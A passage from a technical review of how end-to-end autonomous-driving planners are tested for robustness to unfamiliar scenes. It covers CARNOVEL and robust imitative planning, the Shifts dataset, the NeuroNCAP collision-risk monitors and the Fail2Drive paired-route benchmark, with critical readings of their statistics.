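With the controller, reinforcement learning raised the driving score of another planner, Qwen-Drive, from 69.7 to 83.4 and cut its road departures from 66 to 27. Under playback, the same training lowered its score from 78.7 to 39.8 and increased road departures from 26 to 111. Both versions of ReCogDrive showed the same reversal. Two other methods, including NoRD, improved under both conditions, so training on the score doesn't always cause this reversal.

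Qwen-Drive's plans show how a good four-second plan can lead to bad driving. In an earlier set of playback runs, 83% of its plans after reinforcement learning included slowing down after the first half second. But half a second later, the next plan usually replaced that slowdown with a speed about 2.2 metres per second higher on average, so the car kept speeding up. A test that uses only one plan can't detect this failure. When the researchers made the car follow its first plan for the full four seconds, switching between the controller and playback hardly changed the score.

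Playback is unrealistic because no real car follows a plan perfectly. Still, the reversal shows that an improvement in the PDM Score can depend on the controller, even when the planner and the scenes stay the same.

### Two tests on familiar ground

Even a perfect correlation between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores would be weak evidence about robustness to distribution shift, because both benchmarks mostly test planners in the kinds of places and situations they trained on.

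Suppose two planners both score 92 on NAVSIM and 85 on Bench2Drive, but only one of them would brake for an animal. If neither benchmark includes an animal on the road, their rankings of the planners will agree perfectly without revealing this difference.

Pseudo-simulation introduces one kind of shift by displacing and rotating the starting positions, which *Driving on Registers* (2026), the paper that introduced DrivoR, describes as forcing a model to generalise beyond its training data. But the positions are at most 2 metres to the side of the human's path, and the streets, obstacles and traffic come from the same recordings. The second stage can therefore show whether a planner recovers from a small error in a scene like those it trained on, but not how it handles an unfamiliar scene.

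## How did CARNOVEL test driving in unfamiliar scenes?

CARNOVEL (2020) is a set of driving tasks in the CARLA simulator, on kinds of road that were absent from the tested planners' training data. Filos and colleagues built it because an existing closed-loop test, the CARLA Challenge, did not measure robustness to distribution shift. The newer benchmarks NAVSIM and Bench2Drive mostly do not measure it either.

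The Challenge used ten traffic situations from a US government list of events that typically precede crashes. It varied the weather, traffic density and starting conditions, but developers could train on the same situations. Two imitation methods, Learning by Cheating (LbC) and the Deep Imitative Model (DIM), trained in one simulated town, Town01, and completed almost 100% of the Challenge in another, Town02. On CARNOVEL's roundabouts, LbC completed 8% of its drives and DIM 20%. Town02 evidently differed from Town01 in few ways that affected how these planners drove.

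### The tasks

Every planner learns from recordings of CARLA's rule-based autopilot driving in Town01. CARNOVEL has 27 test scenes, each with a start and a destination: seven turns that aren't right-angled, four hills, five roundabouts and eleven routes through busy towns. The training drives include no roundabouts, hills or turns of this kind. Each planner is meant to drive every scene ten times from randomised starting conditions, for 270 drives in total.

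A drive succeeds if the car reaches its destination without any infraction. Filos and colleagues also count infractions per kilometre. They assume that the car knows its exact position and that a navigation system supplies the goal, so the car can't fail by getting lost.

### Planning with several models that may disagree

Filos and colleagues' own method, robust imitative planning (RIP), relies on the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data a model trains on. For example, a model may be unable to tell whether the driver will turn left or right at a junction. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more data can reduce it. A planner at its first roundabout has a lot of epistemic uncertainty, but a single network may still assign a high probability to a disastrous path.

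RIP therefore trains several networks on resampled versions of the same recordings. Network *k* estimates how likely an expert would be to drive path *y* in scene *x*:

$$q_k(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_k(s_t\mid s_1,\dots,s_{t-1},x)$$

Here *s<sub>t</sub>* is the car's position at step *t*, and each factor is a normal distribution whose centre and spread depend on the earlier positions. In a familiar scene, the networks have learned from similar examples and should rate a path similarly. In an unfamiliar one, nothing in their training makes them agree. RIP measures its uncertainty about a path by the variance of their ratings:

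$$u(y)=\operatorname{Var}_k\big[\log q_k(y\mid x)\big]$$

It can choose a path in two ways. Worst-case planning judges each path by its lowest rating from any network, while averaged planning uses the mean rating from all *K* networks:

$$y_{\text{worst}}=\arg\max_y\,\min_k\,\log q_k(y\mid x)\qquad\qquad y_{\text{average}}=\arg\max_y\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log q_k(y\mid x)$$

When the car has a destination, both versions add a term that favours paths ending near it. DIM has the same structure but uses only one network.

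Suppose a car reaches its first roundabout and its goal is on the far side. Three networks score three possible paths, all of which end equally close to the goal. A score closer to zero means an expert would be more likely to take the path.

| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the island | −1 | −12 | −11 | −8.0 | −12 |
| Round it at normal speed | −2 | −2 | −8 | −4.0 | −8 |
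| Round it slowly | −5 | −5 | −6 | −5.3 | −6 |

A planner that uses only network 1 drives over the island. Averaged planning goes around it at normal speed. Worst-case planning goes around it slowly, because no network rates the slow path below −6. The variance of the networks' ratings is about 25 for the path over the island, 8 for the normal-speed path and 0.2 for the slow one.

Averaged planning averages the logarithms of the likelihoods, so one network can rule out a path if it gives it a likelihood near zero. This makes the method more cautious than averaging the likelihoods themselves, which would choose the path over the island because network 1's likelihood of e<sup>−1</sup>, or 0.37, outweighs two values close to zero.

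Neither version helps if all the networks make the same mistake. If all three rated the path over the island at −1, both versions would choose it and the variance would be zero.

RIP starts from a random path and repeatedly adjusts it to improve the rating. Filos and colleagues also tried choosing from 64 fixed paths, which they obtained by grouping the expert's recorded paths. This was 20 times faster and worked as well in familiar scenes, but it did noticeably worse in unfamiliar ones. This is presumably because few of the expert's paths in Town01 curve the way a roundabout does.

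In the code excerpt in Filos and colleagues' blog post about the project, the line for worst-case planning mistakenly negates the ratings before taking the minimum, so it selects the most optimistic network instead of the most pessimistic. The post links to a separate full implementation, which may not have this mistake.

### Forecasting and driving results side by side

Filos and colleagues tested RIP on the nuScenes prediction challenge and CARNOVEL. They also included a best-case version of RIP, which trusts the most optimistic network. The table shows the average displacement error of a single forecast in Boston (minADE with *k* = 1) and the percentage of successful drives in each group of CARNOVEL scenes. CIL is an older imitation method that follows commands such as "turn left".

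| Method | nuScenes error (m) | Abnormal turns (%) | Busy towns (%) | Hills (%) | Roundabouts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIL | – | 66 | 5 | 60 | 20 |
| LbC | – | 0 | 20 | 50 | 8 |
| LbC, privileged | – | 3 | 65 | 5 | 0 |
| DIM | 3.64 | 74 | 47 | 70 | 20 |
| RIP, best case | 3.53 | 69 | 51 | 75 | 6 |
| RIP, average | 3.39 | 84 | 65 | 98 | 38 |
| RIP, worst case | 3.29 | 87 | 63 | 88 | 42 |

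Lower prediction error didn't always go with better driving. Worst-case planning has an error about 10% lower than DIM's and succeeds about twice as often on roundabouts. Best-case planning also has a lower error than DIM, but it completed only 6% of its roundabout drives, compared with DIM's 20%. Four closely related methods are too few to establish a correlation, and each had to be trained separately for nuScenes and CARLA.

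The best-case version of RIP has as many networks as the other two, but it did no better than DIM overall. RIP's advantage therefore comes from how it combines the ratings and not simply from having more networks.

The comparison with LbC is harder to interpret. Even the privileged version completed none of its roundabout drives, so poor detection can't explain the failure. The cause may be the route instructions. DIM and RIP plan towards a goal location, whereas LbC builds on CIL and follows commands such as "turn left", which give little guidance at a roundabout. DIM is therefore the fairest baseline. The privileged LbC also slightly outperformed both main versions of RIP in the busy towns (65.5% against 64.5% and 62.7%), although Filos and colleagues write that RIP consistently beat the existing methods.

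Filos and colleagues could not test distribution shift on nuScenes because the challenge fixes the training and test scenes, which come from the same two cities. The challenge also doesn't supply goals, so RIP only had to find the path that its networks rated most likely.

Another problem with the comparison is that three of the published forecasting models (MTP, MultiPath and CoverNet) have exactly the same errors listed for Boston and Singapore. Filos and colleagues copied these numbers from an earlier paper, which probably gave one result for the whole test set. If so, they are comparing results for one city with results for both. The difference matters because the methods they ran themselves all did worse in Singapore, where DIM's error was 3.82 metres and worst-case RIP's was 3.43.

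### How much the success rates can show

Fifty roundabout drives are less evidence than they seem, because they all take place at five roundabouts. Filos and colleagues give the success rate of worst-case planning as 42% ± 6.32 and that of DIM as 20% ± 9.42, and label the margins as standard errors. The numbers instead match the standard deviation across ten rounds, with each roundabout driven once per round. Only one combination of results fits worst-case planning: two roundabouts completed in nine of the rounds, and three in the other. DIM completed one roundabout in eight rounds, none in one round and two in another. (LbC's margins fit five rounds, not the stated ten.)

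If every drive had an independent 42% chance of success, the results would have varied between rounds by about 22 percentage points, but they varied by only 6. The random starting conditions therefore seem to have made little difference, and worst-case planning probably completed mostly the same two roundabouts each time. If so, the rise from 20% to 42% is about one more roundabout out of five.

CARNOVEL also has no familiar routes to compare with the unfamiliar ones. A roundabout may be harder than an ordinary junction even for a planner that has trained on roundabouts, so a low success rate doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from unfamiliarity. Fail2Drive (Gerstenecker et al.) avoids this problem by pairing each unfamiliar route with a familiar one at the same location.

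The training data make the cause of failures even less clear. Codevilla and colleagues added noise to their expert's controls, but the autopilot drove without it. A planner that ran wide on a roundabout may therefore have failed because it had never learned to correct its own errors, so CARNOVEL tests the combined effect of an unfamiliar road and the planner's own mistakes.

Some statements in the paper also disagree with its tables. Filos and colleagues write that LbC and DIM both scored "almost 0%" on roundabouts, but DIM's score in the table is 20%, or ten successful drives out of fifty. They also write that averaged planning commits 0.26 infractions per kilometre on hills, but the table's heading multiplies the same 0.26 by 10<sup>−3</sup>, which would be one infraction every 3,800 kilometres. The text must be right, because the 40 hill drives covered only about 7.8 kilometres in total,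 at an average of 196 metres each, and a single infraction over that distance is 0.13 per kilometre. The table's figures are probably infractions per metre.

The infraction rate can be misleading even in the right units. On the abnormal turns, the privileged LbC had fewer infractions per kilometre than worst-case RIP (3.68 against 4.91), but it completed only 3% of its drives, compared with 87% for RIP. LbC also drove about twice as far per attempt, perhaps because it missed the turn and continued along a road with fewer hazards.

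### Can the planner tell that it is about to fail?

Filos and colleagues defined a detection score because a success rate doesn't show whether a planner had any sign of trouble before it failed. The score is the correlation between a planner's uncertainty and its infractions within four-second windows, a length they took from research on drivers' reaction times.

To test detection, they collected 50 scenes for each method that ended in a crash and recorded the method's uncertainty four seconds before impact. RIP's variance was a useful warning of the crash. DIM has only one network and therefore no variance, so they used the low likelihood of its chosen path instead, but this did not work as a warning. This fits the idea behind RIP, since a single network can be confident and wrong. But the test, as they describe it, includes only drives that ended in crashes. An alarm that was always on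 would catch all 50, so we can learn little from the result about how often RIP would raise false alarms.

The recovery score is the percentage of successful manoeuvres in unfamiliar scenes where planners that ignore epistemic uncertainty fail. Suppose the baselines fail in eight scenes and RIP succeeds in four of them, for a score of 50%. If the researchers add a stronger baseline that fails in only four of the eight, and RIP succeeds in one of those, RIP's score falls to 25% although its driving hasn't changed. Filos and colleagues conclude that RIP has a higher recovery score than the baselines, but the definition almost guarantees this because it selects scenes in which the baselines fail. The ordinary success rates are better evidence of how RIP compares with the baselines.

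The adaptation score measures how much a planner's success rate rises as it receives expert demonstrations during the test. Filos and colleagues used it to evaluate AdaRIP, a version of RIP that learns from an expert as it drives. Unlike DAgger, AdaRIP requests a path from the expert only when the variance of its chosen path, a measure of uncertainty, exceeds a threshold. It then follows the expert's path, stores it as a new training example and updates its networks.

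Filos and colleagues tested AdaRIP on one abnormal turn, one busy-town route, one hill and one roundabout, chosen because RIP did worst on them. CARLA's autopilot provided the expert demonstrations, and success rates rose as their number increased from zero to three. This is some evidence that unfamiliarity caused part of the original failures, since a few examples would not help much on a route that was too hard for the planner. The test doesn't show that a planner that has learned one roundabout can drive another. Filos and colleagues also warn that AdaRIP may get worse at driving in familiar scenes as it adapts to new ones.

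Filos and colleagues set AdaRIP's threshold to keep missed warnings at a chosen level, which doesn't limit unnecessary requests for help. These requests do no harm in a simulator, where the autopilot can answer immediately. A person in a moving car would need time to look up and take over, and might stop paying attention after enough false alarms. They also note in their blog post that running several networks may take too long when a decision is urgent.

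The paper's code, OATomobile, runs on CARLA 0.9.6, while Fail2Drive extends version 0.9.15. Testing a modern planner on CARNOVEL would therefore take some conversion work.

### Testing detection on 600,000 recorded scenes

Researchers next tested RIP's uncertainty estimates on real traffic, but in open loop. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) introduced three datasets for studying distribution shift. Its vehicle motion dataset contains 600,000 ten-second scenes that the self-driving fleet of Yandex, a Russian technology company, recorded in six places. A model receives the first five seconds of a scene and forecasts the movement of other vehicles over the next five. The training data come only from Moscow in dry weather, while the main shifted test data come from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor and include rain and snow.

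Malinin and colleagues used RIP as their baseline, with two types of network. Forecasts were worse in the unfamiliar cities, Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. For an ensemble of five simple imitation networks, the error of the best of five forecasts was 0.78 metres in Moscow and 1.01 metres in the unfamiliar cities.

They argue that a model's uncertainty should predict its errors, and that it matters less whether the uncertainty identifies a new city. A model may forecast well on an easy street in Ann Arbor and badly at a strange junction in Moscow. Their main measure is the error-retention curve. The scoring program sorts the scenes from the most certain forecast to the least certain, keeps a fraction *r* of them, and replaces the rest with what really happened. The average error over all *n* scenes is then:

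$$R(r)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{rn}e_i$$

Here *e<sub>i</sub>* is the error of the *i*-th forecast in that order. The model's score is the area under the curve from *r* = 0 to *r* = 1, and lower is better.

Suppose a model makes four forecasts with errors of 1, 1, 2 and 8 metres, an average of 3. If it is least certain about the worst forecast, replacing that one first reduces the average to 1 metre. If it is least certain about one of the best, the first replacement reduces the average only to 2.75 metres. Replacing the forecasts from largest error to smallest gives an area of about 0.81, while the reverse order gives 2.19, although the forecasts are the same. A random order gives an area of 1.5 on average, half the average error.

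For the same five-network ensemble, the average error across all the test data was 1.08 metres, with each forecast weighted by the model's confidence in it. Random uncertainty would give an area of about half that, or 0.54. RIP's actual area was 0.26, so its uncertainty was informative about the size of its errors.

The models' uncertainty was almost useless for detecting the shift. Malinin and colleagues measured detection by ROC-AUC, the probability that a random scene from the shifted data has higher uncertainty than a random scene from Moscow. The RIP ensembles and single models scored between 50.9% and 52.8% on the final test data, where 50% is chance. In the other two Shifts tasks, weather prediction and translation, the best uncertainty measures reached about 80% or more. Malinin and colleagues suggest that traffic is so unpredictable everywhere that the effect of a new city is hard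 to see. This is compatible with RIP's success before crashes in CARNOVEL, because predicting a crash is a different task from recognising a new place.

The dataset is still in use. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) tests a new shift detector on it, on altered driving behaviour in another dataset, and in a simulator.

In the retention curve, replacing an uncertain forecast with what actually happened represents handing control to a person who responds instantly and is never wrong. The handover doesn't affect the next scene, because the scenes are separate recordings. A warning that comes too late to brake also counts as much as an early one. To find out whether an uncertainty estimate would prevent crashes, researchers have to let it influence the driving.

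### Letting the warning apply the brakes

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested the camera-based model UniAD in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that reconstructs nuScenes scenes and stages near-collisions in them. Another road user is stationary in the car's path, approaches head-on or comes from the side. A separate program estimated the collision risk of each of UniAD's plans, and if the estimated risk was too high, the car braked to a stop and stayed there.

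They compared three such monitors. The simplest is a rule that checks whether UniAD's plan overlaps the paths it forecasts for other road users. The other two are versions of RiskMonitor, a small network trained to recognise plans that lead to collisions. One version uses only UniAD's internal features, and the other also uses the distances between the plan and the forecast paths. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

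| Scenario | UniAD alone | With overlap rule | RiskMonitor, features only | RiskMonitor, with distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 36.6 | 1.4 | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| Head-on | 85.2 | 81.6 | 43.6 | 55.6 |
| From the side | 70.0 | 16.8 | 30.0 | 14.8 |
| Average | 63.9 | 33.3 | 26.5 | 23.7 |

Even the simple rule roughly halved collisions, so UniAD's forecasts often included dangers that its planner failed to avoid. The rule barely helped with oncoming traffic, where both versions of RiskMonitor worked better.

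Monte Carlo dropout, an uncertainty estimate similar in spirit to RIP's, randomly switches off parts of a network, repeats the calculation and measures how much the results vary. Filos and colleagues had tried it as an alternative to training several networks. When Xiong and colleagues applied it to UniAD, the spread of the plans' end points predicted collisions in NeuroNCAP no better than guessing, with a ROC-AUC of 50%. This isn't a direct test of RIP, which compares ratings of a single path, but it shows that disagreement doesn't predict collisions for every planner or every way of measuring disagreement.

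The fall in collisions probably overstates how useful these monitors would be. Every NeuroNCAP scenario is dangerous, so stopping is nearly always right and unnecessary braking is not penalized. The test covers one planner in 14 recorded scenes. RiskMonitor was also trained on the same three kinds of near-collision in other scenes, so the test doesn't show how it would respond to an unfamiliar kind of danger.

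Xiong and colleagues measured false alarms on ordinary nuScenes recordings, where they counted a plan as a collision if it passed within a metre of another road user. With one false alarm every two minutes, the better version of RiskMonitor detected 34–54% of the collision episodes, depending on the planner. With one every 30 seconds, it detected 71–84%. A car that stopped that often would be unusable. Xiong and colleagues don't claim that the system is ready for real roads.

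It is unclear whether a monitor needs a planner's internal features. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared monitors that use these features with simple ones that use only the car's state and the model's visible outputs. The simple monitors did better for both the planner VAD and a model that draws road maps, and adding internal features to them brought no clear improvement. Xiong and colleagues' results partly support this finding, since the features-only RiskMonitor was not significantly better than the overlap rule in average precision on any of the four planners they tested on nuScenes. Adding the distances produced most of the improvement.

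Newer tests measure how early a monitor warns of a failure. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) runs three planners on Bench2Drive and pairs their internal features with the failures that occur as they drive. It scores a monitor by the share of failures it catches and by the seconds of warning it gives, counting a missed failure as zero seconds. Unlike the Shifts test, this one runs in closed loop.

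*AutoAgent0* (2026) tests a system that monitors a planner and intervenes without retraining it. Its monitor test uses 80 pairs of Fail2Drive routes, each with a familiar and an unfamiliar version. The familiar routes provide a check for false alarms, which both CARNOVEL's crash test and NeuroNCAP lack. A false alarm occurs when the monitor takes over on a road that the planner would have handled by itself, and any progress the car loses counts against the monitor.

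## How can a simulator isolate the effect of one change in the scene?

In a simulator, researchers can run the same stretch of road twice and change only one thing between runs. The main CARLA benchmarks before 2026 instead changed the town, the weather or both, or moved a familiar situation to a different place. CARNOVEL had no familiar routes for comparison, so it couldn't separate the effect of unfamiliar roads from that of harder ones.

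### New towns and new weather

In CARLA's original 2017 benchmark, planners trained in Town01 and then drove in both Town01 and Town02, in familiar and new weather. *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021) describes Town01 as a town of one-lane roads and T-junctions, and Town02 as a smaller version with different textures.

Planners improved quickly on this test. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) lists results for the new town and new weather with traffic. A model from 2017 completed 42% of its drives, and two years later Learning by Cheating completed 100%. Learning by Cheating later failed most of its drives on CARNOVEL's roundabouts.

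The original benchmark also counted a drive as a success if the car reached its destination, even if it hit something on the way. NoCrash, which Codevilla and colleagues introduced in 2019, ends a drive at the first significant collision and adds much heavier traffic. It kept the two towns and a similar weather split, with four types for training and two for testing. In the town and weather held out from training, their best model completed 90% of the hardest drives in the original benchmark but only 24% in NoCrash's dense traffic. The town was no less familiar than before, so most of the added difficulty came from the traffic and the stricter rule.

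Changing the town and weather together also makes failures hard to explain. *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (2019) reports that, on NoCrash, its agent did about as well as Learning by Cheating in the training weather but far worse in the test weather. The agent stopped when it faced sunlight reflected off the road and stayed there until time ran out. Someone who saw only the combined score for new town and weather might have thought the new streets caused the failures.

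Leaving a larger town out of training has a similar problem. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) trained a privileged planner with and without data from Town13, then tested it on long routes there. Without that data, its score fell from 28.6 to 13.4 on a version of the Driving Score adapted to long routes. But Town13 had supplied almost 40% of the training data, and the team replaced it by repeating data from other towns. The second planner therefore also trained on less varied data, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from that and how much from not seeing Town13.

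### Short routes with familiar situations

CARLA's public competition, the Leaderboard, moved the emphasis from new streets to difficult traffic. Its second version has 39 types of situation, such as roadworks or a car cutting in, on official test routes of 7 to 10 kilometres. Jia and colleagues noted in 2024 that every entry scored below 10 out of 100. Scores on such long routes are noisy because the penalties are multiplied together. In their example, a car that covers 90% of a route scores 90 if it runs no red lights, 63 if it runs one and 44.1 if it runs two.

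Jia and colleagues designed Bench2Drive to test each situation separately. Its 220 routes cover 44 types of situation, the Leaderboard's 39 and five new ones, with five routes for each. Each route is about 150 metres long and contains one situation, so a failure in one doesn't lower the score for the next. They also group the situations into five skills (merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs), because a single average wouldn't show that a planner brakes well but can't merge.

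Bench2Drive also includes a common training set, because earlier teams had collected their own data and nobody could tell whether a better score came from the method or the data. A privileged expert recorded its 10,000 clips in 12 towns and 23 types of weather, spread evenly over the same 44 situations as the test. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of Bench2Drive with 220 new routes but the same 44 situations.

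This makes comparisons between methods fairer, but it lets a planner score well by memory. Suppose every set of roadworks in the training data has a warning sign, a row of cones behind it and a blocked lane. One planner learns to steer around anything in its lane, while another learns to change lanes whenever it detects cones. Both pass all the roadworks routes, in any town or weather, because the cones are always in the blocked lane. Their scores would differ only if someone moved the cones or took them away.

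### Editing the scene object by object

PlanT 2.0 suits such edits because it receives a simple map and a list of objects with their true positions. A researcher can move a construction site by changing some numbers, whereas a camera-based model would need new images. The planner scored 92.4 on Bench2Drive's Driving Score, which is strong enough to make its failures interesting.

Gerstenecker and colleagues moved a construction site from the car's lane to the opposite lane, and then to the right of the car's lane. PlanT 2.0 still planned to swerve as if the site were straight ahead. When they put the site back in the car's lane and removed the cones but left the large warning sign, PlanT 2.0 planned to drive into the sign. The planner had learned to respond to cones, much like the second planner in the example.

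They also found another case of causal confusion by changing the car's own orientation. In four scenes, oncoming traffic made it unsafe to pass an obstacle, and PlanT 2.0 correctly planned to wait. When they rotated the car by about 10 to 15 degrees, the model's planned speed jumped to that of normal driving. The expert in the training data only pulls out when the road is clear, so a car at that angle nearly always has a clear road ahead in that data.

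In a third test, a parked car was about to pull out. PlanT 2.0 planned to slow down as it approached, but within 6 metres it planned to drive at 36 km/h, although the parked car hadn't moved. CARLA uses the ego vehicle's speed to time when the parked car pulls out. PlanT 2.0 could recognise the arrangement of parked cars and brake early, which delayed the parked car's movement, so PlanT 2.0 got closer to it than the expert ever had. PlanT 2.0 then drove on and hit the car.

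Most of these edits are open-loop tests and provide little evidence about models that use cameras, so the same team built a closed-loop benchmark around the same idea.

### How Fail2Drive pairs its routes

Fail2Drive (April 2026) has 100 pairs of routes in Town13, a map of about 100 square kilometres with residential, industrial and rural areas. The routes average 219 metres. Both routes in a pair have the same location, road layout, traffic and destination. One uses an ordinary CARLA situation, or sometimes none, and the other introduces the change that Gerstenecker and colleagues want to test.

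There are 17 types of change in four categories. The last column of the table gives the average change in score for the four learned models that did well on familiar routes (HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0).

| Category | Types | Example of a change | Correct response | Change in combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 5 | Roadworks in the opposite lane | Drive on normally | −4% |
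| Visual, braking | 5 | An animal crosses instead of a pedestrian | Brake | −7% |
| Visual, steering | 3 | Unfamiliar objects block the lane | Steer around them | −34% |
| Behaviour | 4 | Trucks block the whole road | Stop and wait | −54% |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the Driving Score and Success Rate, and the gap is the relative difference between the two versions of the routes:

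$$\text{HM}=\frac{2\cdot\text{DS}\cdot\text{SR}}{\text{DS}+\text{SR}}\qquad\qquad \text{gap}=\frac{S_{\text{unfamiliar}}-S_{\text{familiar}}}{S_{\text{familiar}}}$$

If no drive succeeds, the harmonic mean is zero, even if the cars covered most of their routes.

A low score on the changed routes would mean little if the routes were impossible to drive. To check this, the team extended PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert with access to the simulator's true data, to handle the new situations. Its Success Rate was 97.0% on the familiar routes and 95.3% on the changed ones, so nearly all the changed routes are solvable. The team wrote the additional rules for these situations, so the small gap isn't evidence that rules generalise better than learning.

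Developers are not allowed to train on Fail2Drive's routes, situations or added objects. They can use models, including large language models, that were pretrained on other data. The routes and objects are public, so the rule depends on developers' honesty.

### Results for seven learned models

Gerstenecker and colleagues ran every model with three random seeds. The table gives the average results, with the relative change in Success Rate in the last column.

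| Model | Input | Familiar DS | Familiar SR (%) | Unfamiliar DS | Unfamiliar SR (%) | Change in SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Camera | 24.7 | 39.1 | 24.5 | 31.4 | −19.7% |
| UniAD | Cameras | 47.5 | 36.3 | 44.0 | 27.6 | −24.0% |
| Orion | Cameras | 53.0 | 52.0 | 51.2 | 46.0 | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Cameras | 74.1 | 70.7 | 67.1 | 56.7 | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | Camera | 82.6 | 79.3 | 71.7 | 55.0 | −30.6% |
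| TransFuser++ | Camera, lidar | 83.3 | 78.5 | 75.4 | 61.1 | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True positions | 87.8 | 85.0 | 73.3 | 58.0 | −31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | True data | 95.6 | 97.0 | 94.0 | 95.3 | −1.8% |

The Success Rate of the seven learned models fell by 22.8% on average. PlanT 2.0 was the best on familiar routes but came second to TransFuser++ on unfamiliar ones, and SimLingo fell from second to fourth. The top four models scored close together on unfamiliar routes for a test with 100 routes, so their exact order matters less than the size of the drops.

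Driving Scores fell by only about 9% on average because they include partial credit for drives that count as failures in the Success Rate. TCP's Driving Score is lower than its Success Rate, so some of its successful drives must have scored below 100. This is probably because of the penalty for slow driving, which can lower the Driving Score without making a drive unsuccessful.

SimLingo and Orion both build on large language models, whose pretraining might have helped them with unfamiliar objects. Orion had the smallest relative drop in Success Rate but still completed fewer than half of the unfamiliar routes, and SimLingo had one of the largest drops. Two models are too few to show whether this kind of pretraining helps, but it didn't prevent large drops.

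### Detecting an obstacle and still hitting it

A camera-based model may hit an obstacle because it didn't detect it or because it chose the wrong response. PlanT 2.0 helps separate these explanations because poor detection can't cause its failures.

On the blocked roads, the car has to wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes the obstacle. PlanT 2.0's combined score was 69.5% lower than on the matching open roads, the largest drop among the four stronger models. TransFuser++ had the smallest drop, 26.7%. In one of its failures, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle across the road but still planned to continue at full speed, so better detection wouldn't have prevented that crash.

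Closed-loop tests on altered roadworks confirm what the earlier edits suggested. PlanT 2.0's combined score was 100 on normal roadworks and 0 after the team removed the cones but left the large warning sign. TransFuser++ depended on the sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to 0 without it, while SimLingo's fell from 76 to 56. Gerstenecker and colleagues think TransFuser++ had learned the specific lidar pattern that CARLA's roadworks produce. This is plausible, but the models differ in more than their sensors, and TransFuser++ already failed most of the normal roadworks.

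Every model failed when a wall blocked the road, and the scores of the four stronger models fell from about 100 to 0. Most of the walls had a full-size photograph of a road on them. SimLingo followed the road in the photograph and reported a vehicle in it, but at a plain brick wall it tried to change lanes. The photographs can't explain PlanT 2.0's failures because that model receives no images. TransFuser++ also failed, although a flat wall and an open road produce very different lidar readings.

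When a group of pedestrians walked along the lane ahead, SimLingo's score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it collided in 87% of its drives. It often slowed down but drove into the pedestrians when they paused, and its text output described a car or cyclist that wasn't there. HiP-AD sometimes tried to overtake the pedestrians, with mixed success. The ability to follow a slow car evidently didn't carry over to following pedestrians.

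Detection did matter in other cases. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ responded correctly more often to animals with long, human-like legs, such as deer and zebras, than to pigs and crocodiles, which they often missed or misclassified. When unfamiliar objects blocked the lane, TransFuser++ sometimes failed to detect an obstacle that was clearly visible in its lidar data. Its combined score on these routes was the best of any model, but was only 23. PlanT 2.0 scored 12 even when given the true object positions, so its planning failed too.

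A detection error doesn't always cause a driving error. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ often predicted CARLA's usual orientation for parked cars that had been turned to an odd angle, yet they sometimes steered around them safely. A test that scored only the detected boxes would have counted these cases as failures.

With true object positions, PlanT 2.0 can still receive unfamiliar inputs. A row of hay bales appears to it as boxes of unusual size in an unusual place, which its planning network may never have encountered. Its input also omits some of the expert's information, such as roadside fences, and the team found that it scraped along them. Its failures show that this planner can fail even when object positions are accurate, but they don't show how much a camera-based model would improve with better detection.

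### Reading the gap with the score

A planner can have a small gap between its scores on familiar and unfamiliar routes because it already fails on the familiar ones. On routes that require steering around an obstacle, UniAD's combined score was about 7 on the familiar versions and 13 on the unfamiliar ones, an apparent improvement of 84%. Orion's rose from about 23 to 34. Neither result is evidence of robustness, because both models failed most of the familiar routes as well. Gerstenecker and colleagues therefore limit their detailed analysis to the four stronger models.

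The relative gap also depends on the starting point. If one planner's success rate falls from 90% to 80% and another's falls from 40% to 30%, their relative gaps are 11% and 25%, though both fail ten more routes in every hundred. A developer choosing a planner needs to know its score under unfamiliar conditions, and the gap helps to explain where the planner's failures come from.

Some pairs also isolate the effect of unfamiliarity better than others. Replacing a pedestrian with an animal leaves the task the same, so an increase in collisions is good evidence that the animal's appearance or shape caused the problem. But a blocked road is paired with an open one, so the drop includes the difficulty of stopping and waiting as well as the unfamiliarity of the obstacle. This is true of three of the four types in the behaviour category: blocked roads, walls, and pedestrians in the lane. In the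 fourth, a pedestrian crosses at roadworks, and the familiar version has the roadworks without the pedestrian. Unfamiliarity may therefore account for only part of the 54% drop in this category. To separate the two effects, researchers could train a planner on blocked roads and compare its results there with those of a planner that had never encountered one.

Familiar routes without an obstacle are a better control for the robustness category, because the correct response is to drive on as if nothing had changed. Most models did so. The main exception was PlanT 2.0, which made a large detour around a mailbox on the centre line, probably because CARLA usually places a traffic cone there. PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo also drove about 10% slower on these routes, a sign of uncertainty that the Success Rate doesn't record.

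Some penalties make a change in the scene look more dangerous than it is. The share of SimLingo's drives with a stop-sign violation rose from 6% to 33% when the signs had snow or stickers on them. The model had usually detected the sign but stopped too far before the line, which CARLA counts as a violation.

The averages also include extreme situations that few drivers will ever meet, such as a photograph of a road on a wall. These walls appear to make up five of the 100 pairs. Planners completed almost all of the familiar versions of these pairs and none of the changed ones, so the walls account for about 5 points of every strong model's drop. Without them, TransFuser++ would fall from about 77% to 64%, a relative drop of 17% instead of 22%, so most of its drop comes from less extreme situations.

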